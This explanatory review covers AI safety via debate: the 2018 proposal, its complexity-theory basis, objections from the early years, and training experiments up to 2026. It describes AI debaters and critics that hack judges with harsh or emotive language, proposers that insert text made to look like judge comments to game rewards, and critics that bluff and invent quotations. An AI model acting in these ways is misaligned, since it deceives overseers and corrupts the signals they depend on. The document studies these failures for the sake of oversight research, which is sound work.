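# Early objections to AI safety via debate, 2018–2020, and what became of them

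## The debate proposal of 2018 and the claims it rests on

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check for themselves. Two systems answer the same question and argue about their answers before a judge, usually a person, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* in May 2018. They hoped that honesty would be the winning strategy. Over the next two and a half years, they and other researchers worked out reasons why it might not be.

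The proposal belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. Developers need some signal to train a system on. Sometimes a person can supply it by doing the task, as when someone labels a picture and the system learns to copy the label. Sometimes nobody can do the task but anyone can judge the result. For example, few people could write down the joint movements for a robot's backflip, but they can recognize a backflip. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) lists economic policy and the security of a large computer network among tasks "beyond human scale", where one person can neither do the work nor take in enough of it to grade it. Economic growth over several years would show whether a policy was good, but a system that gets one grade every few years learns very slowly.

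In practice developers often reward something they can measure instead. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user satisfaction. A system strongly optimized for high ratings may learn to maintain false appearances or manipulate the people who give the ratings. *Writeup*, an account of later work at OpenAI by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the same problem with a human expert. If a layperson pays a physicist according to how good the answers look, the physicist can earn the fee with lazy or wrong answers that look good to someone who knows no physics.

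Irving and colleagues propose having one AI system look for flaws in another's answer. A person who would never have spotted a flaw may recognise it immediately when the second system points it out. The criticism and the reply to it may also be flawed, so the exchange continues until it reaches a question the person can settle.

### The rules of the game

The simplest version has two debaters, conventionally Alice and Bob, and one judge.

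1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, which means that whatever one debater gains the other loses. Each debater tries only to raise its own chance of winning.

The judge also needs instructions, and Irving and colleagues suggest something like "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The system would train through self-play, debating copies of itself much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go and chess by playing against itself. To save human time, a second model could learn to predict the judge's verdicts and replace the person in most debates. After training, nobody has to hold the debate. If a false answer would lose, a well-trained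 debater opens with a true one, and the user can accept that answer after step 2.

The rules allow both debaters to defend the same true answer, and the proposers hope they will. In experiments, however, researchers usually assign the correct answer to one side (the honest debater) and a wrong answer to the other (the dishonest debater), because this is the quickest way to test whether honesty wins.

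"AI safety via debate" illustrates the proposal with a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. A judge who had to decide at this point would choose Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. The judge's certainty is not a reason to stop, because the judge might have felt certain about Bali before the passport came up, and about Alaska before hearing of the expedited service.

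Most of the relevant considerations never come up in the debate, such as Bali's beaches, the pleasant Alaskan summer, and the existence of Hawaii. The possible arguments form a tree that branches at every statement, and a debate can be short because it follows a single path through the tree. The judge can learn something about the whole tree from that path only if both debaters are strong enough to pick the best branch each time. Similarly, an amateur who could not explain one move of a professional Go game can still count the score at the end, and the result is evidence about which player's moves were better.

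Because a debate follows a single path, Alice cannot switch her answer if she realises halfway through that Hawaii beats both Alaska and Bali. Under the rules she has lost, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. Gordon Worley (2018), in *Thoughts on AI Safety via Debate*, thought it a critical deficiency that a debater who finds a better answer has no way to say so. The 2018 paper already contains a reply of sorts, which is fair if training gets far enough. Irving and colleagues care about how debaters behave at the end of training, when an Alice who knew about Hawaii would have opened with it.

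### One claim and three hopes

The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues present as their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical question, and the claim may hold for some questions and judges but not others.

The proposal rests on the intuition that a dishonest debater has to back up a false answer with further statements that fit everything else the judge can check, while the honest debater needs to refute only one of them. The proposers tried this out on themselves with a guessing game. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, the judge doesn't see it, and each player may reveal only one pixel in the whole game. Alice, who is honest, says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit that it is an eye, so he says the animal is a dog lying in grass and the green is a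 blade of grass. Alice replies that there should then be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle too. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, and Alice reveals it.

OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post that accompanied the paper, reports that the honest player tended to win these games. It also reports that staff usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because inventing a detailed lie is hard mental work. This evidence is thin because the games were informal and the post gives no counts. And if the liar was at a disadvantage partly because inventing details is hard, a fast AI system might not have the same disadvantage.

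If the claim holds, three hopes become reasonable. The first, held by Irving and colleagues, is that both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium of the game, meaning every set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. The second is that training can find these equilibria, at least approximately, and stay near them. Training could fail to do so if the debaters learned honesty, forgot how to expose lies because they no longer met any, and then lost to the next lie. The third is that a debater at equilibrium is about as capable as a system trained with no safety measures. Developers might well not use debate if it meant giving up much capability.

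The central claim about lying and refuting bears directly on the hope about equilibria but gives the other hopes much less support. It doesn't guarantee that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which neural networks learn, can reach an equilibrium, which depends on how machine learning works. The loss of ability is a separate question, since arguing for an answer may take more capacity than just knowing it.

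### From P to PSPACE

The proposers had a theorem about the game's power under ideal play. It comes from computational complexity, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. To apply the theorem, they replaced the human judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. They put no limit on the debaters' computing power.

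With no debaters, *H* can solve the problems in P, those that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. One debater who offers evidence lets it solve problems in NP, those whose solutions are easy to check once found. For example, *H* may be unable to factor a very large number, but if Alice writes down the factors, it only has to multiply them. Alice succeeds if there exists a statement *x* for which *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1, where *q* is the question and 1 means yes.

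With an opponent, the condition is stricter, because Alice needs a statement *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 for every reply *y* Bob can make. The vacation question has this form when the judge can compare any two destinations. Alice names one, Bob looks for a better one, and she is sure to win only if there is none. Two statements are therefore enough to identify the best destination in the world, even though the judge could never go through the whole list. Each further statement adds another "there exists" or "for every" to the condition and moves the game up one level in a series of complexity classes called the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the question, however long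 it takes.

Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many steps solves the problem. The proof takes only a couple of lines because it uses a textbook theorem that every PSPACE problem can take the form "there is a move such that for every reply there is a move such that…", which describes a debate. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and the simulation of a deterministic physical process for exponentially many steps, provided the description of its state stays small.

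Counting prime numbers shows how such a weak judge can oversee such a large computation. There are 6 primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice says there are 7. The judge can add and can test one number for primality, but will not check the whole range. The rules require Alice to split her total between the lower and upper halves of the range, and Bob to name a half where her count is wrong. Her two counts must add up to 7, but the true counts add up to 6, so at least one of hers is wrong. After Bob names that half, Alice splits its count in the same way, so each round halves the range in dispute.

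| Range in dispute | True number of primes | Alice's number | How she splits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 6 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 2 | 3 | 2 in 8–11, 1 in 12–15 |
| 8–11 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 8–9, 1 in 10–11 |
| 8–9 | 0 | 1 | she must call 8 or 9 prime |

If she picks 9, the judge finds that it is 3 × 3 and Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime elsewhere, such as in the lower half, but Bob would have challenged her count there and she would have ended up defending 4 or 6. If she had said 6 at the start, Bob could not have won, because every half he challenged would have contained exactly as many primes as she claimed.

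Finding an error among sixteen numbers takes four halvings. For all the numbers of up to 100 binary digits, about 10<sup>30</sup> of them, it takes a hundred, and the judge still has to do only a hundred additions and one primality test. Bob, however, has to know which half holds the error, and the theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power, which no trained system has. It also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. "AI Safety via Debate" calls the complexity results "analogies only", but uses them to argue that in principle a weak judge can oversee debaters as strong as anyone is able to train, so the supervision signal need not be the bottleneck.

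### The MNIST experiment

In 2018 language models were too weak for real debates, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the image, but the judge did not. Each debater claimed that the image showed a particular digit, and they took turns revealing single pixels, six in all or four in a harder version. The judge then decided which of the two claimed digits better fit the revealed pixels. The whole image stood in for knowledge the judge lacked, and each pixel for a statement in an argument.

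The judge was a small neural network that the researchers had trained beforehand to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels, and then kept fixed. It was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 48.2% with four. When an honest and a dishonest debater chose the pixels, the correct digit won 88.9% of the time with six and 85.2% with four. The test was fairly hard for the honest debater, because the dishonest one tried all nine wrong digits for each image and won if any of them fooled the judge.

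Much of the improvement came from making the dishonest debater commit to a digit in advance. In a second version, the dishonest debater won if the judge settled on any wrong digit, so it could change its claim as pixels were revealed. The honest debater won 74.4% of these games with six pixels and 59.7% with four, which was still better than random pixels, but by much less. This fits the theory, in which an answer stated up front reduces what the honest debater has to refute. The lies that succeeded mostly involved claiming an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to a rule that let the debaters reveal only the bright pixels of the digit, so an honest debater could not show a dark spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

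The experiment could not test most of what the proposal is about. It involved no language, and so none of the ambiguity or evasion that language allows. Every pixel shown was genuine, so the dishonest debater could mislead only by choosing which ones to reveal. The judge was a neural network rather than a human. The debaters were not trained either, but used a search procedure that tried about 10,000 continuations before each move, with full access to the judge's network. The result therefore bears on the hope that strong play favours honesty, for one artificial judge, but leaves open whether training would find such play.

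### Amplification and factored cognition

Debate grew out of an earlier idea of Christiano's called amplification, or iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). Amplification also aims to train a system on questions that a person can't answer, but without a debate. The person splits the question into easier subquestions, copies of the current AI system answer those, and the person combines the results. The system then learns to produce the combined answer directly. This makes it a slightly better assistant, so the person can take on slightly harder questions with its help, and the cycle repeats. Christiano and colleagues tried it on five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and the system learned them almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. However, a hand-written program split up the questions, and they note that the experiments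 didn't test whether people can split up interesting real problems.

The factored cognition hypothesis is that people can answer hard questions through many small steps, each of which a person can understand. *Factored Cognition*, a project page by Ought, a research organisation that worked on the idea, introduces it with a thought experiment. At first, a person has only 15 minutes and a computer to answer questions. Then, during those 15 minutes, the person can also hand tasks to 100 very fast copies of themselves, each with 15 minutes of its own and 100 assistants in turn. Two levels down there are 10,000 helpers, none of whom needs to know the overall problem. The open question is what such a group could and could not work out.

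Debate as the 2018 paper describes it rests on much the same assumption, that the complete case for the true answer exists as a tree of small, understandable steps, even though the judge follows only one branch. The difference is who picks the branch. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving gives the example of people who are assessing a job applicant and don't know that they are racially biased. If they split the question up themselves, they may never think to ask whether the applicant's name is swaying them. An opposing debater who stood to win by raising that point would raise it. Irving also credits AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, with influencing the idea. He had been imagining a module that explains answers, then another that explains the explanations. This seemed hopelessly complicated until he saw that if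 each module looked for flaws in the one before, the result was a zero-sum game, which machine learning was evidently good at.

### Who raised the objections

The first list of objections appeared in the proposal itself, where Irving and colleagues included a section called "Reasons to worry". Its ten headings cover concerns ranging from judges believing what they want to hear to debaters hacking the computer that runs the debate.

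Independent writers on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much informal discussion of alignment takes place, added to the criticism. Worley reviewed the debate paper section by section within days of its release and doubted that debate would work; he disclosed that he was developing a rival scheme. Michael Cohen (2020), in *The “AI Debate” Debate*, worried less about misleading arguments than about a debater that tricks the person in charge into running dangerous code. At Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a mathematical model to find out when the most persuasive answer is also the most accurate.

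The remaining critics worked at OpenAI. In the second half of 2019, a team there had people debate physics problems before human judges and kept changing the rules as the dishonest side found ways to win. The team included Irving and Christiano, and Barnes and colleagues wrote up the work. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano described a dishonest strategy for which they had no remedy in *Debate update*.

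## Does training an AI to win arguments make it truthful?

Worley objected in his 2018 review that debate rewards winning, so a system may learn to say whatever persuades the judge, true or false. People often have reason to lie in debates, and he saw little reason to expect AI debaters to differ. Irving and colleagues hoped that judges would deter lying by punishing it when it was exposed, but Worley found no compelling argument that judges could do this reliably.

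Under the strict punishment Irving and colleagues had in mind, a debater can win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, however many others hold up. They admit that judges may find this unnatural. If Bob makes one moving point and one weaker one, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still believe the moving one.

Strictness also hurts honest debaters, as a reader pointed out in the LessWrong discussion of the paper by Irving and colleagues. Suppose Alice's answer rests on many pieces of weak evidence, and she states her confidence in each as well as she can. She will be somewhat overconfident about some and underconfident about others. Bob can then attack the one she was most overconfident about, and Alice loses the debate just as she would if she had lied.

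In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) dropped the rule that a debater caught lying automatically loses, so judges could still vote for that debater. They note that the conclusion that optimal debaters never lie depended on this rule and on the assumption that lies are easier to refute than truths. Without the rule, lying can help a debater win if the judge likes the rest of the argument well enough.

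Worley also complained that Alice can't switch to Hawaii if she thinks of it too late. This matters less if training teaches her to open with Hawaii. Each time she opens with Alaska and loses to Bali, training makes her a little less likely to open with Alaska again. When she happens to open with Hawaii and wins, training makes that opening more likely. Worley suggested that debate would need a larger process around it that changes or replaces the debaters, and self-play training is such a process.

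His complaint is still partly right, because training can't reward an opening that Alice never tries. Experiments at Google DeepMind in 2026 gave evidence both for and against it. One system had to answer a mathematics problem before it saw any criticism, and could not revise its answer. Its accuracy still improved during training, but levelled off below what the same system reached when it trained on the correct answers.

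### The freedom to be honest

In the 2018 proposal, both debaters may defend the same answer, so neither has to take the weaker side, as somebody usually must in court or in a debating competition. This means that neither debater has the job of fooling the judge. Irving and colleagues count this among their reasons for optimism, since developers don't explicitly train a system to deceive.

A debater that is free to tell the truth will still argue whatever is most likely to win with its judge. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that language models tended to take the side that suited the judge's persona rather than the side that matched their own prior beliefs. Yet the models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. Honesty therefore gave them an advantage of the kind the debate proposal relies on, but they didn't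 choose their sides accordingly.

It is also unclear what a debate between two honest systems looks like. A reader asked Irving and colleagues about this in 2018, and Irving replied that he wasn't satisfied with the picture either. He wrote that if both debaters open with the same true answer, the rest of the debate doesn't matter. He thought the important question was how debaters behave near that point, and whether they might be drawn to agree even on a slightly wrong answer.

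Wells and colleagues ran into this problem in practice when they trained language models on debate games in 2026. When two systems each proposed a solution to a mathematics problem, the solutions were often essentially the same, and the systems then either agreed or argued about superficial details. Rewarding both debaters whenever both seem honest would remove the incentive to quarrel. But unlike a zero-sum game, it would also encourage collusion, because both debaters would benefit from overlooking each other's errors.

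Partly for this reason, the main training experiments of 2026 use a lopsided game in which one system proposes an answer and the other criticises it. The critic is rewarded when the judge rejects the answer, whether or not the answer is right. This guarantees a disagreement. But when the answer is right, the critic's reward depends on arguing against it, so the defence that nobody is forced to lie no longer applies to the critic.

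### Worley's second warning

Worley returned to the subject in 2020, in a comment on Barnes and colleagues' account of OpenAI's debate experiments. He now described the danger as a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stands for once someone optimises it. Training might produce systems that are good at convincing people, whether or not what they argue is true, when the aim was to convince people of true things. The difference would stay hidden on questions whose answers people can check by other means, and show up later on the questions for which they need the system.

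Another commenter, Vaniver, replied that he was also quite worried, but that this was an empirical question about human psychology and training methods. He thought that even a small group of people who can judge debates well would make the method usable, and that it would also help to find out which mental tools good judges need. He didn't see how anyone could settle such questions before people had judged a large number of debates.

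In Worley's scenario, the developers know the right answers during training. In the original proposal, nobody gives the judge those answers, so winning and telling the truth can diverge from the start of training without any visible sign. Researchers can study this by choosing questions with known answers and withholding the answers. They train or select the debaters using only the judge's verdicts, then compare those verdicts with the truth.

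### Did reasoning evolve to win arguments?

Before such experiments had produced much, the dispute depended on an analogy with human evolution. Ngo (2021), in *Why I'm excited about Debate*, drew on the theory of the cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier that explicit reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people and much less for finding things out alone. The theory would explain why people are so overconfident in their own claims, yet people can still reason their way through difficult science. Ngo took that ability as a sign that debate could lead to the truth fairly well even if the training incentives were slightly off. He added that to prevent catastrophes, arguments only need to track the truth well enough to reveal them in advance.

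Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, answered in two comments under the post. In the first, he argued that the evolutionary claim, as Ngo had put it, was obviously false. He supposed that arguments come in increasingly sophisticated types, numbered 0 to *N*, and that a new gene lets its bearer appreciate type *N* + 1. The first person with this gene would find such arguments compelling, but nobody else in the tribe would, so this person would misjudge what persuades the others and argue worse as a result. The gene could therefore spread only if it helped in some way other than winning arguments. Yudkowsky wrote that if arguments had only ever been good for persuasion, there would be no reason for the persuasive ones to also work for building a spaceship.

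Ngo agreed with the point about spaceships and added a clarification to his post. Sperber and Mercier also hold that reason evolved to evaluate other people's arguments, so speakers tried to persuade while listeners tried to tell better arguments from worse ones. With this clarification the analogy holds, but it depends mostly on the listeners. Human listeners evolved alongside the people trying to persuade them. In debate training the judge normally stays fixed while the debaters improve, so the evolutionary argument is much less reassuring there.

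In his second comment, Yudkowsky imagined an AI system that produces sentences, each of which a person rates from 1 to 100. He argued that people's ability to recognise a good argument holds up only against a limited intensity of search, roughly what other humans could manage in the past. A system that searches much harder for highly rated sentences will find ones that make the rater's judgment fail. This argument doesn't depend on which view of evolution is right.

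He made the point with some simple statistics. Let *V* be the true value of a sentence and *U* the rating, and let *D* = *U* − *V* be the amount by which the rating overshoots. Choosing the sentence with the highest *U* selects for high *V* and for high *D* at once. If *V* and *D* are independent and normally distributed around zero, the expected true value of a sentence with rating *u* is

*u* × var(*V*) / (var(*V*) + var(*D*)).

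When both variances are 1, a sentence with a rating of 3 has an expected true value of 1.5. When the variance of *D* is 10, a sentence with a rating of 11 has an expected true value of only 1, and the other 10 points are error. That is still better than picking a sentence at random. The problem is worse if ratings are much less reliable for some kinds of sentence than for others, because a wide search for high ratings then tends to pick the kinds the rater most often gets wrong. Early search engines had this problem. Counting how often a page contained the word "omelet" was a decent way to find omelet recipes until spammers began filling their pages with the word.

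Ngo accepted this argument too, and said it was one reason he liked debate. Debate might let people reliably evaluate more complex arguments. It would still fail at some point, but perhaps only after it had helped researchers find a better method. He had no strong intuition about whether that hope was justified.

Other commenters disagreed about whether an argument can be made safe to judge. William_S suggested that the problem wouldn't arise if a system could output only single steps of a mathematical proof and a person judged each step separately. He thought it worth trying to divide other arguments in the same way. Charlie Steiner doubted that arguments about moral questions resemble the game of Go, the proposal's main comparison for debate. In Go, everyone knows the rules, and no move can rearrange the board so that the opponent has no reply. If human judgement has exploitable weaknesses,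 a system searching for winning arguments will look for them.

Yudkowsky's imaginary system has no opponent, though. In his terms, an opponent who explains why an answer merely looks good makes *D* smaller. But the opponent also searches for whatever persuades the judge, so it adds errors of its own. Only experiments can show which effect is larger.

### Selecting and training for persuasion, 2023–2024

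The first experiments used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Only the debaters could read the story, an advantage that stood in for greater expertise. They could quote from the story, and a program showed the judge which quotations actually appeared in it.

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes training versions of Anthropic's Claude 2 to argue for assigned answers. Neither debater saw the other's argument, because earlier models had failed to engage with their opponents. Each debater's reward was the margin by which the judge favoured its answer. In the main run, Radhakrishnan also trained the judge, using questions with known answers. Debaters from later in training beat earlier ones, and after 50 training steps the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions had risen from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw only the questions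 stayed at about 67%.

That was an improvement in the judge, but it is little evidence in favour of training debaters to win. For any given version of the judge, using stronger debaters had no large effect on accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply when one debater was much stronger than the other, so the advantage of being right was often too small to make up for the difference in skill. Radhakrishnan did not take the result as strong evidence against debate, and thought it more likely that the models of the time were too weak.

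Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found a clearer effect without training the debaters at all. They had a model write up to 16 versions of each argument, and a second model, which couldn't see the story, picked the most persuasive one. Two debaters argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The comparison was consultancy, in which a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question it. Both formats were limited to 900 words. The strongest set-up gave these accuracies:

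| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate | Judge reads the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 93% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more |

The researchers then varied how persuasive the debaters were. In a tournament of 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of selection, more persuasive debaters gained more from defending the right answer. When a debater argued against a copy of itself, the judge was more accurate if the debater was more persuasive. Among consultants, who argue without an opponent, selection helped those defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. The consultants behaved much as Yudkowsky had predicted, but adding an opponent reversed the trend.

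Khan and colleagues' human results come from 953 judgements by 21 judges, selected from an original 30. Letting the judges question the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy. Judges most often chose the wrong side because the honest debater had argued weakly, usually by quoting the wrong passages. More skilful debaters might therefore have done even better.

Picking the best of 16 arguments is a much milder search than the one Yudkowsky had in mind. The underlying models had also already been trained in ways that incline them towards honesty. Khan and colleagues warn that the method may not suit deceptive models, and they expect it to depend on verified evidence. Without the marked quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right.

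Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, applied more pressure in training. They had Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, debate copies of itself. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches. The debate then continued separately from each, and the judge's confidence at the end determined which speech training would favour. The judge was a version of GPT-4 that they had adjusted beforehand so that its confidence matched its accuracy.

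This training raised the model's win rate in debates against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although the debaters were not rewarded for it. The same procedure made consultants more convincing but did not change the judge's accuracy. Debaters learned to quote almost twice as much of the story, while consultants mostly repeated themselves. Debaters who did well with the original judge also did well with a different one (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51, because much of what they had learned worked only on the judge they had trained with.

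However, the gain may not come from refutation, the mechanism that the proposal relies on. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the judge speeches from two consultants, one arguing for each answer, who had not seen each other's speeches. The judge was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% for real debates. Single-round debates, which leave no room for a reply, produced verdicts as accurate as two-round debates. The judge benefited from seeing the best evidence for both answers, but refutation seems to have contributed little. Irving and colleagues had based their central claim on refutation, and these experiments barely tested that claim.

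They also all hid the story from the judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's overview of its safety research, reports that when the judge can see everything the debaters see, debate doesn't do significantly better than asking the weak judge directly.

### Reinforcement learning in 2026

Wells and colleagues (July 2026) and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, August 2026) have since trained stronger debaters without hiding anything from the judge. Both groups used reinforcement learning, in which a system makes many attempts and training reinforces the ones that earn more reward. Both chose mathematics problems and a judge weaker than the debaters, and used the correct answers only to measure the results.

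Wells and colleagues used the language model Qwen3-30B as both proposer and critic, and a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the judge. The problems came from mathematics competitions. In the short version of the game, the critic responds once to the proposed solution. In the long version, the proposer then replies and the critic responds a final time. For comparison, they also trained one proposer on the judge's approval with no critic, and another directly on the correct answers.

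Proposals became more accurate in every run. With the weak judge, debate did better than using approval alone and worse than using the correct answers, as the researchers had expected, though they report only one run of each kind. But the judge became less accurate during training. In the long version of the game, its verdicts deteriorated sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it contained an error. In the long version, it would first agree that the solution looked correct, then attack it in the final statement, when the proposer could no longer answer. This is judge hacking, which means winning the judge's approval by exploiting its weaknesses instead of through the quality of the answer. A stronger judge also became less accurate under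 these tactics, but more slowly.

Answers improved even though the judge rejected good ones, probably because of how training uses the verdicts. The proposer makes eight attempts at each problem, and training compares each attempt with the average of the eight. Suppose the judge accepts 30% of the correct attempts and 10% of the incorrect ones. It rejects most correct attempts, but they still score higher on average than incorrect ones, so training reinforces them. A judge that is far too harsh can therefore still be useful for training, as long as it accepts correct answers at a higher rate than incorrect ones.

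Kenton and colleagues used a larger model from Google's Gemini 2.5 family, harder problems, and a smaller Gemini model as the judge. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. The proposer's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. The word limit for critiques varied by run, from 50 to 150.

The experiment tested whether a critic prevents reward hacking, in which a system earns high rewards without doing the task well. Without a critic, the proposer quickly began to hack the judge. Its reward kept climbing while its accuracy peaked and then fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained passages made to look like comments by the judge or a critic. Although nobody was changing the judge, it checked the solutions less and less carefully, and its written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to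 500.

With a critic, the proposer didn't learn these tricks, and the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% with training on the correct answers, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference. This gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on accuracy staying near its peak. On a real task without known answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall, so they don't know when to stop training.

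They also told the proposer to give wrong answers. At first it did so, sometimes writing that it was supposed to be wrong. Training then taught it to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, because correct solutions won more often. This is some of the best evidence so far that training to win can push a model towards the truth. Kenton and colleagues call it a relatively mild test, since an instruction is easier to override than a learned habit of dishonesty.

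### A truthful proposer and an untruthful critic

The two studies' findings differ less than their headlines suggest. In DeepMind's early runs, which had no word limit, the critic also hacked the judge. Its critiques became very long and it won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrain the players. Wells and colleagues let each statement run several times as long as DeepMind's critics were allowed, so one would expect a more aggressive critic.

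With such a critic, accuracy collapsed in the DeepMind study but kept rising in the July study. The comparison with the average may explain part of the difference. If the critic wins nearly every debate, correct and incorrect solutions earn almost the same reward, and the proposer has nothing to learn from. The July runs lasted about a hundred steps and may have stopped before that point. Kenton and colleagues also note that the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems before training, and suggest that this was why Wells and colleagues weakened it by cutting its reasoning short. It may therefore have improved partly by recovering skills it already had. Running both set-ups on the same models and problems would settle the matter, but nobody has done so yet.

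Word limits are an awkward remedy, because a subtle error can take more than 150 words to explain. In one case, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, and the critic began bluffing and made up quotations from the solution. Adding a second round, in which the proposer could reply, made the verdicts more reliable and raised accuracy almost to the level the normal judge reached with a single critique. But the proposer's replies were full of capital letters and accusations against the critic.

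Rewarding the critic for being truthful seems the obvious alternative. Kenton and colleagues tried this in a side experiment, using the correct answers to reward a critic for leading the judge to the right verdict. The critic learned very slowly. The same model easily learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when trained only to do that, so it could recognise the truth but had trouble persuading the judge. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too hard to sway or its verdicts too noisy.

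Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie, since developers keep only the proposer's first answer after training and discard the rest of the debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts, and they consider its lying part of how the method should work. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had hoped that both debaters would tell the truth at equilibrium. The critic models DeepMind trained gave little support for that hope. DeepMind instructed the critic in some runs to confirm correct solutions and in others to make the strongest case against them. By the end of training, it behaved the same way under both instructions and rarely conceded anything.

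In these experiments, the same model gives the first answer and acts as the critic. The training that makes its first answers more accurate also rewards it, as critic, for attacking correct answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton want to prevent reward hacking because a model rewarded for bad behaviour in one place may come to behave badly elsewhere. The same worry applies to a model rewarded for bluffing as a critic, but neither study measured whether the bluffing spreads.

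## Can people judge debates between systems that know more than they do?

The training experiments since 2023 used AI models as judges, but the 2018 proposal depends on people. Its theorem assumes a judge who never makes a mistake, and people make predictable mistakes that a debater could learn to exploit. Irving and colleagues described several ways a human judge could fail, and wrote that only experiments could show whether people judge well enough.

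### How a judge could fail

Belief bias is people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion, whatever its logic. Suppose one debater, Alice, opens with a false statement that the judge already believes. A debate follows a single line of argument, and the best line for her opponent, Bob, may rest on a premise that both debaters know to be true but the judge doesn't accept. Bob would then lose despite being right. Strong debaters would also learn to influence the bias itself, which Irving and colleagues thought would help if belief bias is easier to reduce than to increase, and do harm otherwise.

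A judge may also lack the concepts that an argument uses. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem and a definition. They narrow their disagreement to one small step. Both accept that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique, but Alice denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who knows none of these terms can still see that this contradicts what she has accepted, so Bob wins. Alice can't switch to another lemma, because she began by claiming that Lemma 23.8 was the first mistake.

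Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy, since a debater might slip in a step that looks logical but hides a flaw. The example shows how easily this could happen, because mathematicians who call a left adjoint unique mean that any two are isomorphic, which is weaker than being identical. The distinction doesn't matter here, but a judge who doesn't know the terms can't tell when it would, and has to rely on the other debater to point it out.

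Even if every statement is simple, a debate could run to 100 of them when the judge can keep only three in mind at a time. In theory this does no harm, because the PSPACE result still holds for a judge who sees only a few statements at once. But Irving and colleagues thought that people who judged this way might make more errors in practice. They suggested asking for the judge's opinion at several points in the debate. If each new statement near the end still changes the judge's mind, the method isn't working.

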